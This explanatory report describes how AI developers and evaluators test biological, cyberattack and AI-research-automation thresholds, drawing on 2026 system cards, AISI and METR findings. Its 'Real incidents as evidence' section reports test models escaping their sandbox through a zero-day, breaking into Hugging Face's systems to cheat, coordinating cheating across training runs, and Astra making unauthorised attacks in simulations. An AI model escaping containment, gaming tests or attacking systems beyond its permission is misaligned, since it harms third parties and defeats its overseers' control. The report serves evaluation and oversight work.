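In an invented example, a novice wants to rescue a failed experiment. The novice has to notice and describe the problem, get a correct answer, and carry out the repair. Suppose that novices manage the first step 50% of the time, get a correct answer from a web search 60% of the time, and manage the repair 60% of the time. They then rescue 18% of experiments. A model that answers correctly 90% of the time raises this to 27%, an uplift of 1.5 times. Even a model that was always right would raise it only to 30%.

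A knowledge test measures only the middle step, working out an answer. The question writers have already noticed the problem, described it and supplied any relevant picture, and nobody has to carry out the answer. Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift because their tasks also ended with an answer on a computer. But the novices using the models did worse than the models alone, which suggests that some of the models' capability is lost before any laboratory work begins.

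Future models could also help with the other two steps, by prompting users with better questions or detecting mistakes shown in a photograph. About 60% of the AI group in the laboratory trial already uploaded images. Users may also get better at getting help from models. The trial is therefore good evidence about novices using AI in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about novices using late-2026 models.

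### The case against the tests, and for acting on them

Ho and Berg reviewed the published biological tests of eight AI companies in June 2025 and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had quickly reached very high scores on most of the public ones. For most other tests, the companies published too little for an outsider to know what a score meant. Withholding some details keeps dangerous information from spreading, but that doesn't justify leaving out harmless facts such as the range of possible scores.

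Readers mostly have to trust the companies, which have a motive to test too lightly because a worrying result means costly safeguards. The amount of testing reported also varied. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published information about biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The tests also did little to answer two objections from sceptics. The first is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which people learn only through practice. The second is that attackers need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Hong and colleagues' later trial addresses the first objection but not the second, because participants received a laboratory and its supplies. Ho and Berg had warned that such trials could overstate the danger by providing equipment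 an attacker would lack, or understate it by giving participants less time and motivation than an attacker would have.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the need for hands-on skill is an overrated barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. In their view, safety assessments that rely on this barrier and on inadequate tests create a false sense of security. One successful bomb-maker shows that the barrier can be overcome, but is little evidence of how many people it stops or whether it is equally weak in biology. The laboratory trial provides some evidence on both questions, since about 94% of its participants failed to complete the core sequence, but five people completed it in eight weeks without AI.

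Despite their criticisms, Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Opus 4. The tests covered a decent part of the path to a weapon, and models were doing well on them. These results made the danger plausible and hard to rule out, but fell far short of proving it. Waiting for proof also means a long delay. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the paper reporting it appeared the following February. A developer that waited until then to add safeguards would have sold its model without them for months, and might already have replaced the model.

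This reasoning supports precautions that a company can later relax, but it is a poor basis for claims about how dangerous a model is. A developer too uncertain to rule out CB-1 is also too uncertain to say how many novices its model would enable.

### New weapons and the latest ratings

Testing whether AI can help create new weapons is harder because a realistic test could create one. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that using specialised biological software to design a new virus, and then testing how harmful the virus is, would probably be too dangerous and too costly. Developers therefore test related skills on harmless problems.

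For CB-2, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on two such tests. In one, the model receives measurements of how well certain RNA sequences perform an unknown function, and must predict the results for other sequences and design better ones. Since 2018, Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology, with a time limit of two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Its average score was above the 75th percentile of these people on both parts of the task, and one attempt beat the best human score on prediction. This is a stronger human comparison than the survey of expert opinion used for OpenAI's protein test.

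In the other test, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 outperformed a simple use of a specialised protein model, but there are no human scores for comparison. Anthropic regards success on either test as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents.

Expert red teaming relies more on people's judgement. Specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, then rate the help they got. In this case the scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

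Anthropic also held an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in AI models, had 16 hours to use a model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise can't show how much it contributed.

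Anthropic treats both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It is less certain about CB-1 than this rating suggests, because its summary states that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but after the detailed results it concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold. Anthropic has little reason to determine whether the model does, since the safeguards for CB-1 are already in place. OpenAI rates Astra and GPT-6.2 at High in biology, below Critical. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the CCL, which a model has to reach first. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold.

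The CB-2 decision is harder because Mythos 5.1 already matches some of the best people on a short design task. Anthropic based it mainly on weaknesses reviewers noticed. The model rarely offered new ideas, gave overly optimistic plans until challenged, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and made mistakes only an expert would catch. A person with those faults would be a poor replacement for a world-leading specialist.

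However, most reviewers used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that the same weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. If so, the reviewers underestimated the finished model on the qualities that kept it below the threshold. Anthropic has seen similar faults in the finished model and considers its conclusion sound, though with modestly less confidence. As a precaution, it restricted Mythos 5.1's help with advanced biology more tightly than Opus 5's.

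## How are cyberattack thresholds tested?

Cyberattack tests can be much more realistic than biological tests. Testers can put real software on an isolated computer, tell a model to break into it, and see whether it succeeds. Nobody is harmed as long as the isolation holds. Choosing the target is the hard part, because breaking into a neglected office network is little evidence that a model could break into a well-defended bank.

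### What the thresholds require

An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw in software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. Unlike Google DeepMind, OpenAI bases its cyber thresholds on exploits and zero-days.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | Develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |
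| OpenAI's Critical, first condition | Find zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits "without human intervention" |
| OpenAI's Critical, second condition | Plan and carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by a novel strategy, given only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind's Cyber uplift level 1 | Give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |

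The description of High comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of the two conditions. The levels are closer together than their names suggest, because a model that can write zero-day exploits against well-defended systems is already at High. To reach Critical, it mainly has to do so against more systems and without human help.

"Hardened" means that engineers have added protections that make a flaw difficult to use even after an attacker has found it. A hardened product, such as a web browser, has these protections built in. A hardened organisation also has people and software watching for intruders. An attack counts as a success against a hardened product if it works on the version the public uses with every standard protection switched on, and against a hardened organisation if it works on a network whose defenders are trying to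 stop it.

"Many" has no number attached. Suppose testers choose two systems and the model breaks into both. A model that could break into only 22% of such systems would still succeed both times about 5% of the time, so the result can't confidently rule out a share that low. Ten successes out of ten would raise that share to 74%. But even 22% may count as "many", since it would be 110 systems out of 500. Testers therefore have to decide whether "many" means a number or a share, and avoid choosing only the kinds of software the model handles best.

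An attack can reasonably count as "without human intervention" if nobody gave the model an idea or steered it away from a dead end, even though someone has to choose the target, supply the tools and start the model. Testers can check for such help if they keep a complete record of the run. "Critical systems" could mean either software that much else depends on, such as an operating system, or the computers that run hospitals and power stations.

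DeepMind defines its threshold by an outcome and specifies no task, so a tester would have to convert any result on a browser or a practice network into an estimate of expected harm. The definition doesn't state whether to subtract attacks that defenders prevent using the same model, although Google cites automated defence as a reason for not recommending stricter security for models at this level. Google also tracks a lower level for biology but has none for cyber.

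A model could also exceed DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's, the reverse of the case that Anterola and colleagues described. For example, a hypothetical model can't find new flaws but helps 20,000 petty criminals exploit old ones, and each does an extra $100,000 of damage a year. DeepMind might well consider the total, $2 billion a year, severe, but the model meets neither of OpenAI's conditions for Critical.

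### Puzzles with human solve times

The simplest cyber tests are puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. Testers build a small system with a deliberate weakness and hide a piece of text, the flag, behind it. A model passes if it retrieves the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. About a year later, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had 68.6%.

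AISI also uses its narrow tasks to calculate time horizons, much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

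In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

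The February estimate changes little when any one model is left out, ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. The time horizons of the newest models are much less certain because the tasks have become too easy for them. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so its results can't show at what task length it would begin to fail.

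AISI obtained these results with a limit per task of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it also makes the horizons a poor basis for a threshold, because a well-funded attacker could use more tokens.

A pass can also be misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag by exploiting a flaw in the test's design has shown some skill, but not necessarily the one the testers wanted to measure.

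### Searches for flaws in real software

Tests on real software may require a model to exploit a known flaw or find a new one. ExploitBench tests the former, using 41 past flaws in the part of a browser that runs programs from websites. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and gets full marks if it takes complete control on any of them. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

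OpenAI warns that Astra may owe part of this score to its training data, which could include old flaws and published accounts of them. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw described in its instructions, then recalled and used a different old flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the end of Astra's training data. Astra took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and also found and used two zero-days. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online commentary, gives Astra's score on the newer set as 39%. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI reports the newer results as complete takeovers, while ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress. But if 39% is roughly right, the perfect score on ExploitBench greatly overstated how well Astra handles unfamiliar flaws.

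Searches for unknown flaws avoid this problem because nobody has published the answers. The security company Irregular tests models on current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some challenges required finding a new flaw, and others required using a known one in a realistic setting.

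| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. A target that is "hardened" enough to stop most human attackers may therefore not stop a model. Failing all seven Elite challenges also doesn't rule out some ability at that level, because a model able to solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

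### Simulated networks

Breaking into one program is usually only part of an attack. To test whether a model can carry out a long operation, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, one of two such "cyber ranges". The model must move through the network and take sensitive data from a protected database. As *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, the attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones, and a model may use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

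In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished 3, up from 2 in its first 10 attempts.

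With only ten attempts per version, the improvement between April and May could be luck. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes out of ten, and about 26% to 88% for six out of ten. But the newer version also completed AISI's second range, a simulation of an industrial site called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither the earlier version nor any other model had completed it, which makes a real improvement more likely.

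As in the earlier five-stage example, small gains at each step compound over a whole attack. If all 32 steps must succeed and each has the same independent chance of success, a model needs to succeed at 96.3% of steps to complete 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% to complete 60%. This gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of completed attacks.

The ranges are easier to attack than real networks. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain. The systems contain deliberate weaknesses, no defenders or defensive software respond to the attack, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Finishing a range therefore shows that a model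 can sustain a long attack without help, but not that it can defeat a well-defended network.

These two abilities can differ widely within one model, as tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 show. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation in July by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But it never took full control on a set of 41 exploit tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Finishing the range is therefore weak evidence that a model meets the first condition for Critical.

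Moonshot AI later published the weights of its model Kimi K3, so anyone with suitable hardware can now run a model that has finished the range. AISI separately found that two other open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Its publication list up to late October includes no post on Astra's performance on either existing range.

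### How OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests on Astra and some expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day and called the evaluations preliminary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* emphasised that the company had not yet classified the model as Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

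On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold, and it published the details in the system card two days later. By then it had replaced the two tests it had relied on for the High rating with harder ones, because models scored too well on the old tests to be told apart. On Sandbox Bench, an internal test of software similar to some that OpenAI uses, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the software flaws in that test were zero-days. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

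The most direct evidence came from trials supervised by OpenAI's own security experts. Astra received a goal, the source code of a widely used product, ordinary research tools and web access, and could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

One target was a browser. Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, the finished attack could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a certain file in the browser. The other target was a hardened operating system, and Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of it within 12 hours.

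These trials satisfy "hardened" fairly well for products, since the browser attack worked on the version people use. They nearly satisfy "without human intervention". As far as OpenAI's account shows, the request to adapt the exploit contained no technical idea, but Astra learned from it that the first version was not good enough. A strict reader could count that as intervention. An attacker with no expertise could have given the same instruction after noticing that the exploit had failed on an ordinary copy of the browser.

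The evidence for "many" is weaker. Two products are too few, so the case depends on Astra's zero-days in other products. For example, Irregular found that Astra could exploit zero-days in a popular database system and a mobile phone. But Irregular turned off one of the main protections in its browser test, and it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI may have got further because it gave Astra internet access and had many copies work together, whereas Irregular kept its tests offline. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently.

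The evidence for the second condition, a complete attack on a hardened target, is mixed. In Irregular's simulations of long operations, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios. But on tasks that involve avoiding detection, it scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra improved least in this skill, which matters most against an organisation with active defenders.

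OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the first condition, but in softer terms. OpenAI describes the systems as "well-protected" rather than hardened and critical, and says that no person guides "each step", which would allow some guidance. The system card gives a numerical cut-off for every biology test of the Critical level, but none for cyber. OpenAI wrote that its investigation "all together" had led to the conclusion, so it ultimately had to judge whether strong results on several kinds of target amounted to "many hardened" systems.

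That judgement is reasonable, but someone who reads "many" as most hardened systems, or who requires success against fully hardened ones, could place Astra near the top of High. Outsiders can't settle the question, because OpenAI has withheld the names of the products while their makers repair the flaws. The higher rating is more credible because it brought OpenAI burdensome safeguards and delays. Independent tests also found a large improvement, which matters because a company may gain some prestige from announcing that its model is uniquely powerful.

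### Real incidents as evidence

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking one of its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the models used a zero-day vulnerability to escape and then obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The Decoder reported at the time that Hugging Face had fended off the attack, though with real effort. Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face removed the models after they broke in.

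The incident provides a kind of evidence the AISI ranges can't, because the defenders were real and nobody had planted weaknesses for the models to find or given them a way into Hugging Face's network. The models had a general goal, to do well on the test, and worked out for themselves that breaking into another company would help. This resembles the second condition for Critical more closely than anything in a capture-the-flag challenge does.

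Astra was not involved in the intrusion, however, and OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has placed at Critical. OpenAI therefore did not consider the intrusion enough to place the models responsible at that level. That decision is consistent with the threshold's wording, because one company is not "many" systems and it is disputable whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. But the second condition does not require many targets, so an earlier model had already met the threshold in July if Hugging Face's defences count as hardened and the strategy counts as novel.

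A single incident can show that a model was able to do something under the conditions at the time, but not how reliably it would do it again, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed unnoticed. The conditions may also have been unusual. According to CSIS, models in training had been using shared infrastructure to coordinate their cheating for weeks before the attack, and OpenAI had repaired the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. A test with a fixed number of attempts gives a success rate, and other testers can repeat it.

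Incidents depend on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a simulation of the same test, with decoy systems that a model might attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. Yet Astra is the more capable attacker on almost every test of skill, so judging ability by incidents alone can mislead. Astra may also be less restrained in other settings. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than previous OpenAI models in AISI's own simulations.

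When a threshold is based on ability, an incident is best treated as showing the minimum a model can do. If a model has broken into a real company, its developer can't use a low test score to argue that it is unable to, and should look for what the test missed. A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence of safety, because a capable model may never have had the opportunity or the propensity to attack.

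Incidents matter more for DeepMind's threshold because they are the only direct evidence of real-world harm. An investigator would still have to estimate what the attackers could have done without the model and how often similar attacks would happen. The Hugging Face case fits poorly with a threshold based on uplift because no human attacker received help.

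## How are thresholds for automating AI research tested?

Developers set thresholds for automating AI research because, although the research itself harms nobody, it could produce models with dangerous abilities in other fields before anyone has prepared for them. Google treats this ability as a risk factor for several paths to severe harm, and one that could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI. Someone who stole a model that could do all of an AI company's research, and who had enough computers, might soon use it to build a far more powerful one.

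Suppose a developer needs nine months to build safeguards against a new ability, and starts when its tests suggest that the ability is a year away. If progress continues at the usual pace, the safeguards are ready three months early. If AI doubles that pace, the ability arrives after six months, and the safeguards are three months late under the same policy. AI could speed up work on safeguards too, but some protections, such as the screening of DNA orders, depend on people outside the company.

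### Matching researchers or speeding up progress

| Threshold | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 |
| OpenAI's Critical, first condition | The model works as a research scientist at a superhuman level |
| OpenAI's Critical, second condition | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and this lasts for several months |
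| Google DeepMind's acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind's automation level 1 | The model can take over everything done by "any team of researchers at Google" that works on making AI more capable, for about the same total cost |
| Anthropic's | AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress |

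The wording of OpenAI's thresholds comes from the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The superhuman scientist and automated Google team thresholds compare AI with people. Anthropic's doubling, DeepMind's acceleration level and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up are based on the pace of progress, regardless of who does the work. OpenAI's High threshold combines both approaches, because it compares the help AI gives researchers with the help of an extra colleague.

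In Google DeepMind's threshold, "any team" could mean every team or at least one. A model that could replace the people who maintain a company's training data, but not those who design new kinds of model, would meet the threshold only on the second reading. Google DeepMind worries that a model at this level could quickly lead to much more powerful ones, which suggests that the phrase means every team. The speed thresholds also differ. If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would be past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's fivefold condition. It would be unclear whether the company had reached DeepMind's acceleration level, because DeepMind doesn't attach a number to "substantially".

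A company can meet one kind of threshold without the other, especially when computing power limits its research. In an invented laboratory, each improvement to a model takes ten weeks. People spend two weeks designing experiments and writing code, and the experiments then occupy the laboratory's computers for eight weeks. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

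S = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If a model could do all the researchers' work instantly, as well as they do and at the same cost, f would be 0.2 and s would be infinite. The laboratory's progress would then be only 1.25 times as fast, far short of doubling.

A different model can't design experiments, but it rewrites the experiments' code so that they run three times as fast. The experiments then take about 2.7 weeks instead of eight, and the people still need two weeks for their part, so the laboratory progresses 2.1 times as fast without replacing anyone.

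The first result assumes that automated researchers need as many experiments as human researchers do. If they chose experiments well enough to need only half as many, each improvement would take four weeks and progress would be 2.5 times as fast. The speedup from automation therefore depends heavily on whether better ideas can substitute for computing power.

Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law. Anthropic has seen its effect, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, the time people needed to review it became the bottleneck.

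### Tests on research tasks

In one test, Anthropic gives a model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's best model in May 2025 made the code about 3 times as fast, and its best model in April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

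Like the second model in the invented laboratory, the skill this test measures matters when computing power is scarce. But a person achieves a speedup of 4 times in about a working day, and might get much further in a month. A speedup of 52 times is possible only because the original code was very inefficient. Engineers have already spent a long time improving the code companies use for their largest models, so it probably has much less waste to remove. Even if every experiment in the invented laboratory ran 52 times as fast, progress would be only 4.6 times as fast, because the people's work would still take two weeks.

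Public tests also become saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish between models. In one test, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. Anthropic argues that even unsaturated public tests can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

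OpenAI has published some evidence of this kind. On 6 September 2026 it said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The tasks are ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

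| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that fails most four-to-eight-hour tasks when working alone is unlikely to do well alone on tasks that take days. The intern claim can still be true, because OpenAI's definition includes human direction, but the agent would then need a good deal of help from the people directing it. An intern is also a lower standard than the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's High threshold.

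The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the chances were independent, an agent would complete it alone about 7% of the time. A mid-career engineer whom a company would want to keep does far better. But OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much the agents help researchers overall, and researchers can do the tasks that agents often fail.

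A survey of OpenAI's researchers comes closer to measuring that help. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power. If an assistant were as useful as a researcher, giving one to everybody would in effect double the team, and the team would be willing to lose up to half its people to keep the assistants. The median answer of 40% is not far below that. However, these answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and some respondents may have been thinking of colleagues they could easily spare.

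Cost also matters, at least for DeepMind's automation level. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and almost $6 million. An experienced engineer at such a company might cost about $600,000 a year in total, but $6 million would pay for a team. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

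These tasks all have fairly clear goals, so success at them is weak evidence that an agent could choose a worthwhile research question or work on one that has no set method.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". The figure was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervised the work counted as led by Claude.

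Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so a model's idea of what counts as leading affects the result. A model might give too much credit to the agent that wrote a report and too little to the person who asked the right question. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of it was, which is doubtful if choosing what to study is the last part to be handed over.

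The index also can't show whether Anthropic has reached its threshold, because it measures who leads the research, not how fast it progresses. Claude could lead a quarter of the company's research without changing its pace.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two, and so had not produced a sustained doubling. METR read a private version of the report and found the judgement there less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how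 close the estimate was to two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

On the same day, METR published a broader investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. METR relied in part on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast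 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of the threshold. If the pace has tripled, the same share gives 2.6 times, which is above it. METR's estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic having crossed the threshold or not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed it. A strict reading of "sustained"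 could still delay that conclusion, since much of the acceleration is recent.

The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different treatments of the benchmarks gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. A point on such a scale also may not represent the same amount of progress at every level, so some have proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, instead.

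Estimates of acceleration also depend on whether they include unreleased models. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who saw only public models would have underestimated the acceleration.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That could be true even if overall progress only doubled, because by the formula above, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work roughly doubles the overall speed. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity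 differs from a company's rate of progress.

Staff also told METR that AI contributed mainly as an assistant and rarely did research entirely by itself. Anthropic is thus close to or past its speed threshold, but people still do work that a model would have to take over to meet DeepMind's automation level.

### A company's own progress as evidence

For AI research thresholds, Google's framework allows evidence of how much AI has accelerated the company's own work, alongside tests. It does so because Google doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. In biology or cyber, an attacker might put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company's testers did, so those tests have to be conservative.

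This is sensible as far as effort goes, because Google's researchers have the computers, the latest models and every reason to use them well. A result from their daily work also avoids the artificiality of a test. But another group could get more out of a model with no more effort, through better tools or a better way of dividing the work, so slow progress at Google doesn't prove that its models could not speed up research elsewhere. Evidence about speed also comes late, because acceleration can be measured only after it has begun. OpenAI acknowledges this in its framework, which calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator and the superhuman scientist a leading one.

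Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. An article on a Russian technology site, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), describes the evidence. Google surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of proposed code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April, and people had to edit the rest. Argon solved about half of an internal set of research problems.

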